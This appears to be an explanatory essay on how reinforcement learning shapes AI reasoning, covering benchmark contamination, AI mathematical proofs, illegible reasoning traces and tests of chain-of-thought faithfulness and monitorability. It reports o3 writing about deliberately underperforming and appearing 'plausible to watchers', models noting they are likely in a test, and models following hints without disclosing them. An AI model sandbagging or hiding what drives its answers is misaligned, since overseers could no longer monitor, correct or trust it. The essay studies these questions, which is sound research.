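Scores on SWE-bench Verified also increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, which is why OpenAI stopped reporting them. A model that has read the human-written fix might reproduce it from memory, and its patch would then pass the tests, and perhaps satisfy a maintainer, through imitation alone.

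Developers can also measure qualities of code that tests don't. In June 2026, the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark on which more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each. According to AI Beat, the maintainer of each project wrote a scoring guide with six criteria, including correct behaviour and whether the change might break something later. If developers used guides like these as rewards, reinforcement learning would constrain style too. But the reward would then depend partly on human taste, which a program can't check as reliably as it can check an output.

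Much professional work has no tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. An earlier round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

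Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in that earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. That could widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, whether the models were trained to imitate human text or optimised for solved problems.

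### Languages that models have rarely seen

A model that can sort numbers might have learned a general method or just what sorting usually looks like in Python. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* by giving models simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. BF has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that the computer can follow in any direction. The prompts contained the full rules of the language and worked examples.

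Most models did very badly in BF. With one worked example, o1 printed a two-letter word correctly 71% of the time, while none of the five other models did so more than 3% of the time. In 95% of attempts, o1 also wrote a program that copied five characters, compared with 9% for the next best model. But only 1% of its programs for sorting five items worked, and none of the other models' did. In Befunge, several models could print a word after ten examples, and GPT-4o always succeeded. Every model failed almost every time it tried to calculate factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

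Han and colleagues think that predicting text teaches a model to rely on familiar patterns of tokens, and that later reinforcement learning can't fully undo this. They would rather have models first learn to reason from rewards on simple artificial tasks, and then learn natural language. They support this with an experiment in Go on a small board, in which starting by imitating strong players limited what later reinforcement learning could find.

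The BF results partly support them. o1 was the only model in the comparison with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it did far better than the others in a language that must have been rare in its training data. This is some evidence that rewarding success makes a model's methods less dependent on the form in which it first learned them. However, o1 also differed from the other models in other ways, and it had no such lead in Befunge.

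It's less clear that the failures show a lack of human-like reasoning. A programmer who can sort numbers in Python would probably need several attempts and a way to run the program to do the same in BF. These models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### How familiar the ideas in AI proofs are

In mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is correct, and specialists can judge whether the ideas in it are new. The best-documented case is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The aim is to place n points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

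Erdős used a square grid. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point in the middle of a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor turns all these distances into 1. With the best choice of number, a grid of n points gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs of points at distance 1, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős believed that no arrangement of points could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

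In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved his conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs for some fixed ε greater than zero. In one explicit version, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed positive value.

Nine mathematicians then published a shorter proof, along with their reactions, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of a square grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, and let the size of the system grow without limit. That last step was new for this problem, but mathematicians had known the main tools for decades and had used similar ones to pack spheres and design codes.

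The specialists mostly recognised the ideas. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, called the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of the original grid that is easier to see with hindsight. He thinks people missed it because a mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things together: work on the problem seriously, try to disprove something that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be worth the time, and know enough class field theory to complete the construction. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and with knowing a vast range of techniques.

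W. T. Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by roughly the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so a 10-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts and a 30-bit hint about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to use a series of ever larger number fields in a particular way. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. The proof that solved Erdős's related problem about distinct distances would probably need a longer list, because it drew on several surprising ideas.

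This suggests that a model could be much better than people without reasoning very differently at each step. It knows more of the literature, and it can follow unpromising leads that a person would drop out of concern for their career. The model then differs in how it spends its effort, but the mathematics itself can still be familiar. However, Gowers admits to "speculating wildly" and notes that a lot of thought may lie behind each step the model writes down. He also expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be harder to explain away as easier than they looked.

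The published remarks include a few lines of the model's reasoning trace. One passage describes very complicated algebraic examples as a possible source of counterexamples and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A mathematician might write the same thing in a notebook. Other choices are harder to explain. The model built its number fields in steps of three, although steps of two would have been simpler to write down, and the only explanation in the trace is a vague remark about "nuisances". It also used many prime numbers where one is enough, as the mathematician Will Sawin noticed after reading the proof. The mathematicians call that part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle". Their comments are more informative about the model's ideas than about its writing, because people had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the explanation before most of the mathematicians saw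 the proof.

### Whether one disproof is typical

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, since a computer might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) made a broader version of this point in August, arguing that AI results were generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques.

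AI's mathematical ability extends well beyond finding counterexamples. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December, AI systems and people working with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to be true, so no counterexample could have settled it. People helped with some of these results, so they don't only reflect what models can do alone.

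Counting counterexamples is also a crude way to compare styles of reasoning, because the unit distance construction needed deep number theory, while some proofs are routine. Specialists disagree about whether AI proofs mostly apply known techniques, which is a more useful question.

One paper in OpenAI's release is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros from any strip of fixed width in the region where they might lie. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. They also quote the verdict "nothing much" on the proof's originality, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

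Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. People had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's proof doesn't need such a definition. Nobody had found a way around this obstacle before, though going around obstacles is a common strategy in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, a much more favourable assessment than "nothing much".

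The selection of problems may make AI proofs look more conventional than they otherwise would. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and many of the ones it solved probably needed only the right combination of known techniques. People also tend to solve the problems that existing methods can reach.

### Proofs for a computer and proofs for a person

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The computer accepts a proof if every step, up to the stated theorem, follows from the ones before it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. This is easy for the result on the zeta function, because the statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard library.

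Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether anybody could learn from it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Reading those lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. A formal proof spells out steps that any mathematician would skip, so the length alone doesn't make the reasoning strange, but it does mean that a correct proof can exist long before people understand it.

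Many mathematicians think the main point of mathematics is understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." One of Bessis's own favourite theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. A model rewarded for accepted proofs would get credit for finding such preliminaries only if they helped it reach a proof. In a talk reported by The Decoder, Terence Tao warned that results may start to arrive faster than people can review them. He also said mathematicians must explain proofs and work them into textbooks and broader theories.

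The unit distance proof shows that people can do this with a model's work. They shortened the proof, generalised it and replaced its more awkward steps, using concepts they already had. Bloom thinks it taught them something about the problem, mainly that number theory has much more to offer discrete geometry than they had suspected, but he notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

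Most AI proofs offer less evidence than this about how the model reasoned. Like papers by human mathematicians, they usually leave out the failed attempts, and a Lean proof also leaves out the motivation. Of the proofs in OpenAI's October release, only ten came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. For the rest, mathematicians have to guess how the model found the proof.

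## How the language of reasoning traces changes under reinforcement learning

Mathematicians could learn much more about how a model found a proof if they could read its reasoning trace. But in some models trained by reinforcement learning, the wording of the trace has become very odd. Researchers disagree about how common this is, and even more about why it happens.

### R1-Zero and the language reward

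DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples, which makes it the simplest case. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and based the reward only on the answer and this format. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the traces mixed English and Chinese because the base model had learned several languages, especially those two.

The training included a loose KL penalty. Its weight was 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore only kept the model near a version of itself that was at most 400 steps old, so small changes in wording could still add up over the 10,400 steps of training.

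In one respect, the traces came to sound more like a person thinking aloud. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers think this shows that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages. But they also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, and attempts became much longer, so some of the increase in "wait" may just be due to the added length.

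DeepSeek made two changes for R1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style before reinforcement learning, and then added a language-consistency reward. This reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, so if the target is English, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns 0.9. This is a strong incentive to reason in the target language, because if a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer after an entirely Chinese trace earns no more than a wrong answer after an entirely English one.

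DeepSeek tested the effect of its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model's traces increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. With it, the traces stayed consistent, the maths score was about the same, and the programming score was slightly lower. Sullivan and Koller cite this result as support for their theorem that limiting drift limits reward, but the support is weak because only one small model was tested and its score fell slightly on one of two benchmarks.

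The language reward also measures only part of what makes a trace legible. A string of random English words would score 1, higher than a clear English argument with a few Chinese terms. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, so Sullivan and Koller think it's unclear how far language mixing counts as drift. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model trained with a similar reward, still occasionally writes the Chinese for "at least" in an English sentence, where its meaning fits.

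Language mixing can also return in later models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, found that 0.55% of the tokens in the traces of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often fitted the English sentence around them, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

### "Marinade" and other odd words

The strangest published traces come from o3. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) includes several of them in a collection of possible explanations. In one, o3 writes about deliberately doing badly on a task and about wanting "to appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" seems to mean people who might check on the model, which is a slightly odd word choice but easy to understand.

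In one reasoning trace, o3 writes an unintelligible passage that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another, it repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each, writes that it is going insane, and then returns to the question in clear English.

In its reasoning on a set of science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do in ordinary text. If people use the word once in a million words, o3 would have used it about once in every 120.

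GPT-5's traces can be just as odd. Sullivan and Koller reproduce one from METR's tests of the model, in which the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" come shortly before the clear "Now final code steps". This example is extreme. In a more typical trace, the model writes in clipped but understandable English that it is probably in a test and that the testers probably expect it to refuse.

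METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found limited evidence that such language had become less common. OpenAI assured METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. This does not rule out other training on the traces, for example to make them easier to read.

Imitation learning may have produced the most bizarre passages in o3's reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning the subtler oddities. In 2026, a researcher who had studied the traces reported that the long repetitions seem to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after reinforcement learning and which included supervised fine-tuning on traces. Before safety training, o3 already used familiar words in unusual senses, and those senses had changed during reinforcement learning.

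### How widespread illegible traces are

Arun Jose looked for the same problem in models from other developers. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical-looking passages within otherwise valid traces, and that removing those passages considerably reduces accuracy. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose listed R1 and Grok 4 among the models with strange traces and QwQ as a milder case. As far as Jose knew, only Anthropic's models didn't produce such traces.

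On Jose's illegibility scale, where higher scores mean harder to read, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the smaller models distilled from R1 about 3.3. The small gap between R1-Zero and R1 is puzzling, because DeepSeek had worked to make R1 more readable. Perhaps that work achieved less than DeepSeek thought, or perhaps the scores measure something different from what bothers an ordinary reader.

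Heavy users of R1 say that its traces are usually easy to read. Some of them suspected that Jose had used badly configured copies of the models, since anyone can host an open model and a host's errors can make a good model write nonsense. According to one account of the exchange, Jose's reply showed that hosting errors couldn't fully explain the unintelligible text. But another critic read hundreds of traces from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Ling and similar models and still couldn't reproduce it. For now, Jose's result is some evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but it is a poor guide to how often a typical user would encounter it.

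The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Deleting part of a trace leaves the model with text unlike what it would normally write, and Jose acknowledges that this alone could lower its accuracy. Rewriting the illegible passages in clearer words, rather than deleting them, reportedly restored performance in some cases. That would suggest the passages contained something useful that ordinary English could express just as well.

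### A comparison of SFT and RLVR

Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of a commercial model's training changed its language. Sullivan and Koller could tell because they trained their own models. They trained copies of three base models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, using either SFT on its worked solutions or RLVR with a variant of GRPO. They trained each model with each method using five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. GSM8K is easy for large models, but two of the three base models could hardly do it, so it could stand in for a hard new task.

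To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the answer. A guess counted as a success if it matched the original model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Sullivan and Koller also had models read traces from their siblings, which were copies of the same base model given the same kind of training with a different seed.

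| Base model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility of RLVR traces minus SFT traces, other readers | The same, sibling readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow. The numbers are areas between two curves, so their sign and relative size are more useful than their values as percentages. The results for other readers barely changed when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of the models with similar accuracy.

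The accuracies before training count a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. The base models didn't stop after answering a problem. They kept generating new questions and answering them until they ran out of space, but the reward depended on the last answer. The Qwen base model scored only 20% when judged by its last answer alone, so about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop.

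Sullivan and Koller conclude that traces drift when a model has to discover new behaviour, as Llama and Gemma did, and hardly drift when it only has to sharpen old behaviour, as Qwen did. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Sharpening could also have raised Llama's single-attempt success rate from 8% to 23%. They would have needed to give the base model many attempts at each problem to find out whether Llama had learned anything new. Qwen also differs from the other two models in its pretraining, and three models are too few to separate the effect of pretraining from that of discovering new behaviour.

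Sullivan and Koller's sample traces contain ordinary slips and repetitions. For a problem about jewels, Llama writes "2 - 25 = 23", clearly reversing 25 − 2, though 23 is the right answer. In a problem about a $100 grooming session for a dog, it writes that the dog costs $100 and then gives the correct discounted price for the grooming. Gemma states twice in a row that there are 38 chicken sausages. A person can follow all of this with a little patience, and Sullivan and Koller agree that it is much milder than the worst of GPT-5's traces.

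The test may also count some traces as illegible just because they are slow to start calculating. For a problem about a shop's customers, the SFT version of Llama starts calculating in its first line, while the RLVR version starts by listing how many customers there were and how many bought one DVD each. Every sentence is clear, but a reader who sees only the first half has less of the solution to work from. The readers may also find the SFT traces easier because these follow the style of GSM8K's solutions, which the readers had quite possibly seen in training.

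The sibling test matters for monitoring because a developer might hope to use one model to read another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, siblings trained by RLVR understood one another's traces less well than siblings trained by SFT. Sullivan and Koller infer that the language changed in a different way in each run. But the same result would also occur if RLVR traces were harder for every model to understand. The gap between RLVR and SFT was also smaller with sibling readers than with other readers, so the siblings may have shared some ways of writing. That comparison isn't exact, since the SFT traces also had different readers in the two tests.

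### What might cause the drift

Most of the argument is about four explanations. 1a3orn groups the first two in the table together as a new language that helps the model think.

| Explanation | How it would happen | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A penalty on length favours fewer tokens | More information in each token |
| Useful private meanings | A word takes on a new sense that helps the model solve problems | Accuracy falls a lot without the odd words |
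| Useless leftovers | Odd text turns up in successful attempts, and training reinforces it | Accuracy falls little or not at all without it |
| Uncorrected drift | Nothing holds the wording in place | Runs drift in different directions, and requiring ordinary wording costs nothing |

One informal test counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models pack more meaning into each token, although this sounds likely because long traces are expensive and many developers penalise length. A model that compressed its traces this way should spread its choices more evenly over its vocabulary, which would raise the entropy per token. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with a lot of reinforcement learning instead had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token in its traces than an ordinary instruction-trained version.

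The test measures how often each token occurs but ignores token order, so it is a crude measure of information. Text written for users also contains varied adjectives that raise the entropy without adding much meaning. Reinforcement learning might first remove these adjectives and only later start to compress the text, and a comparison of finished models would not show these two stages.

A 2026 dispute on LessWrong about whether models are inventing a language includes more specific evidence. On puzzles about events named after animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 becomes terser as its trace goes on and shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations have fewer letters but use more tokens, because "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each and the abbreviations are two. One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the names were written out.

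A length penalty wouldn't teach a model to use abbreviations that save no tokens. People abbreviate this way because they write letter by letter, so the model most likely picked up the habit from human notes. Another trace contains a Chinese phrase with one wrong character that sounds exactly like the right one. People who type Chinese by sound easily make this mistake, but a model doesn't type, so the error comes from imitating human text. DeepSeek-V3.2 also drops verbs such as "is", which does save tokens, so a length penalty may still favour some parts of the shorthand over others.

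None of this explains o3's use of the word "marinade". Researchers who think meanings drift by default said they had claimed only that familiar words gradually take on new senses, not that models invent a language from scratch. They compared this to the way a person's private notes become unreadable to others, and said it would be enough to make a trace harder to monitor. They think some of o3's odd words are useful to it. The sceptics agreed that o3 was unusually hard to read even before its safety training. But they pointed out that models from many other developers write something close to ordinary English, and some of these are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning.

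The reply was that those developers may have trained their traces to be readable. A sceptic objected that this makes the theory impossible to test, because strange traces count as support for it while normal ones are attributed to the developer's precautions. This is a good objection to arguing from commercial models, since outsiders seldom know how developers trained them, but it doesn't show that drift would be rare without precautions. R1-Zero's training is public, and its traces did become harder to read, though the sceptics find them much easier to read than o3's.

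Useless text in reasoning traces could arise from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. If a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning and the attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and keeps wearing them. A Meta report on one of its coding models, quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post, describes a similar pattern in which gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when a few attempts that contain it succeed. This happened especially on long software tasks, where successes are probably rarer and each one is therefore reinforced more strongly.

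Jose favours a variant of this explanation, in which the odd tokens don't express any reasoning but the model has come to depend on them. For instance, it might do some of its reasoning inside the network while it writes them. Removing them would then reduce accuracy.

They might also help a model that is stuck on one approach. 1a3orn suggests that filling the text with nonsense could help because the model's old ideas would then be further back when it tries again. That would fit the trace in which o3 repeats itself, writes about its own insanity and starts again. If this is the reason, the nonsense should come in large blocks, and models that can use tools should produce less of it because they have other ways to stop repeating themselves.

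Deliberate concealment is a less likely explanation for the odd words. A model that used them to hide its thoughts should use more of them when people are likely to be checking its motives. But o3 used "marinade" less in tests of its alignment (6,943 times as often as people do) than on science questions (8,344 times).

The remaining explanation is drift that nothing corrects. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced performance, which is weak evidence against drift as a complete explanation, because requiring ordinary wording shouldn't hurt performance if the drift is random. I don't expect a single cause. 1a3orn thinks a strange word could start as a leftover, survive because it happens to break up repetitive thinking, and acquire a useful meaning later. Different words in the same trace could be at different stages.

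### Why Claude's traces are easier to read

Anthropic's Claude models have had a lot of reinforcement learning, yet their visible traces are mostly in clear English. Sceptics of drift cite this as evidence that reinforcement learning need not make the language of traces strange. The strength of that evidence depends on what Anthropic did to the traces.

Participants in the LessWrong dispute say that Anthropic has said it used to train Claude's traces directly with reinforcement learning and stopped with Claude 4.5. The later models still learned from earlier models' traces through SFT before their own reinforcement learning began. The participants also say that the system grading several recent models accidentally had access to their traces in some training episodes, though it had no instructions about how to use them. Users sometimes see a summary instead of the original trace, but Anthropic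 reported that this happened only about 5% of the time for Claude 4, too rarely to explain the general impression.

The idea that any of this made the traces readable is conjecture. The direct training may have made them readable, and later models may have inherited that style by imitation. It may also be that a model which starts reinforcement learning with a clear style tends to keep it, because it learns from its own attempts. Both explanations could be true, and either would make the text that a model imitates beforehand very important. Bad habits could persist in the same way. Some people suspect that GPT-5 uses o3's odd words because OpenAI trained it on o3's traces, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

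If o3's repetitions came from its safety training, then training on traces doesn't always make them clearer. The best test would be to fine-tune one of two copies of a large model on readable traces, then train both with the same reinforcement learning, but only the leading companies could easily afford this.

### Answers that are hard to read

The wording of answers has changed too, even though people are supposed to read them. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, and added five smaller models for comparison. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and objects described as doing what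 only people or animals normally do, as when code "swallows" an error.

All nine recent models used rare word combinations more often than people do, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs meant for living things. Most also strung more nouns together and put related words further apart. The comparison isn't perfect, because the human conversations came from film subtitles, which are probably simpler than a typical chat about a user's project. Clark and colleagues also didn't test how well people understood the text.

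A second comparison used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly preserves the meaning but replaces the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could probably have avoided it. Most of the difficult features became rarer, especially in conversations and coding sessions. However, machine translation pushes any text towards common phrases, so some of this decrease would occur with human writing too.

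Within the Olmo 3 family, the use of rare word combinations increased from the base model to the instruction-trained model, and again to the reasoning model. This is consistent with later training being the cause, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because the reasoning model was also trained to imitate other models' traces. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

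Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on maths and code rewards dense language, since the reward doesn't depend on whether a person understands it. They think RLVR is a more likely cause of compressed language than training on human feedback, which earlier research had found favours longer answers. They tested part of this idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each description had at least two correct wordings, and in most cases one was shorter, often because it left out an optional "that".

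People include or leave out "that" depending on context. With a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model left it out more than 98% of the time, however small the length penalty was. It also began to leave the word out of constructions it hadn't practised, such as "sure that". A KL penalty made the change more gradual. Only one of four unrelated constructions also became shorter, and only without the KL penalty.

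This shows that a length penalty can make a model's English denser, though not that it did so in Claude or GPT-5.6. When Clark and colleagues trained with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the model's preference for the shorter wording ended up anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed. Both wordings earned the same reward, yet in some runs the model came to prefer one of them completely.

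## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model could sometimes leave out most of its reasoning trace and still give the same answer. The trace may not show how the model reached that answer, just as a student who has seen the answer key can write working that looks as if it came first. Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its trace by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

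### Cutting, altering and replacing a trace

Researchers have run such tests since at least 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues published *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The list problem shows how the tests work. The list is 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the right answer is 5, and the trace is the running totals "3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1, 1".

A researcher could cut the trace after "3, −2, 4" and make the model answer immediately. If it still answers 5, it didn't need the rest of the row. They could also change the fourth total from 3 to 6 and let the model continue. A model that relies on the row will write 8 as the next total and answer 8. If it answers 5 anyway, it may have worked out the answer another way or noticed the mistake, as a careful person would. Or they could replace the whole row with dots, or with the totals for a different list.

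All these changes produce text that the model would rarely write itself. The unusual text might therefore cause a wrong answer even if the model didn't need the original steps.

After cutting a trace, researchers can either make the model answer immediately or let it continue writing, and the two methods measure different things. Du and colleagues, who found the two similar remarks with very different effects in a geometry solution, used the second method and had the model finish the solution 50 times from each point.

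Suppose a model gets the list problem right 99% of the time when it writes out the totals, but can only guess when it has to answer at once. No single step seems to matter if the model can keep writing, because it will nearly always reach 5 from any point in the row. Making it answer immediately shows that the row is essential.

In one of their main results, Du and colleagues found that switching on the long-reasoning mode of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model increased the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the same pattern would appear if the model needed its written steps and reliably reasoned through them to the right answer.

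Their other findings don't have this problem. Harder problems more often had at least one step that changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models were poor at picking out these steps from the text alone, so reading a trace closely can't replace testing it. Extra training helped these models considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

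### What outcome rewards did to 40 kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues made models answer immediately. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts a trace after each token in turn. At each cut k, they recorded the probability pₖ that the model gave to its eventual answer, and compared it with the probability p_T after the full trace:

CIR = average over all cuts of JS(pₖ, p_T)

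JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0, when the two probabilities are equal, to 1. If the model gives its answer a probability of 10% at some cut and 90% after the full trace, that cut contributes 0.53. If the probability at the cut is already 85%, the cut contributes only 0.004.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns what a reader can get from the trace. They deleted the answer from the trace and had another model, GPT-4o mini, work out the answer from the rest, once with the original question and once without. A trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The row of running totals could have a high CIR, because the model might read its answer from the totals, but a low SR, because a reader without the question wouldn't know what the numbers were for.

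Yu and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces. RLVR raised its accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and SR fell on 17. On 18 kinds of puzzle, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

The change depended on the puzzle. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations of lines and the point where they met, and both measures rose. When it had to rotate, mirror and crop grids of numbers, it became more accurate, but its traces became shorter, vague plans that never showed the grid. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved less, SR fell on 63% of the puzzles.

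A weakness of CIR is that it averages over the whole trace, so the score depends on when the model settles on its answer. Suppose a single step raises the probability of the answer from 10% to 90%. If that step comes nine-tenths of the way through the trace, CIR is about 0.48. If it comes after the first tenth and the model uses the rest of the trace to check its work, CIR is about 0.05, although the model needed the step just as much. Training that led a model to check its answers more would therefore lower its score.

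Yu and colleagues answered this by training further models on the same puzzles without letting them write any reasoning. On the puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. On the other puzzles, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. Most of the low scores therefore seem to come from puzzles where written reasoning didn't help the model.

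Yu and colleagues then picked eight kinds of puzzle on which the model scored near zero, and added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the SFT stage, they trained the model only on explanations that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if to teach a student, leaving out the final answers.

| Example traces used before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
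|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. With SFT first, both measures kept rising during RLVR, though the reward still depended only on the answer. The same reward therefore strengthened the link between trace and answer when SFT came first and weakened it when RLVR started without SFT. Perhaps the examples taught the model a method that works only when it writes out the steps, so that rewarding correct answers also favoured good steps.

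Yu and colleagues found that the SFT examples weren't essential. When they skipped SFT and added either CIR or SR to the RLVR reward, both measures generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR just by repeating the question in its trace, so they also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

These requirements didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, at least on puzzles suited to a 3-billion-parameter model, although Sullivan and Koller's theorem that capping language drift also caps reward might suggest that they must. The added rewards didn't reliably help with puzzles the model could hardly ever solve, since those rewards contain no information about how to solve them.

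### Hints and the "free gift"

Another test changes the question instead of the trace. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave reasoning models questions with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If a model switches its answer to B because of the hint, a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint. According to Du and colleagues, the models often followed hints without mentioning them.

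Early in RLVR, models' traces often seemed to reveal more of what influenced their answers, even though training did not reward this. With longer training, the improvement tended to level off or reverse. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined when this happens. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a trace what a model is doing and why.

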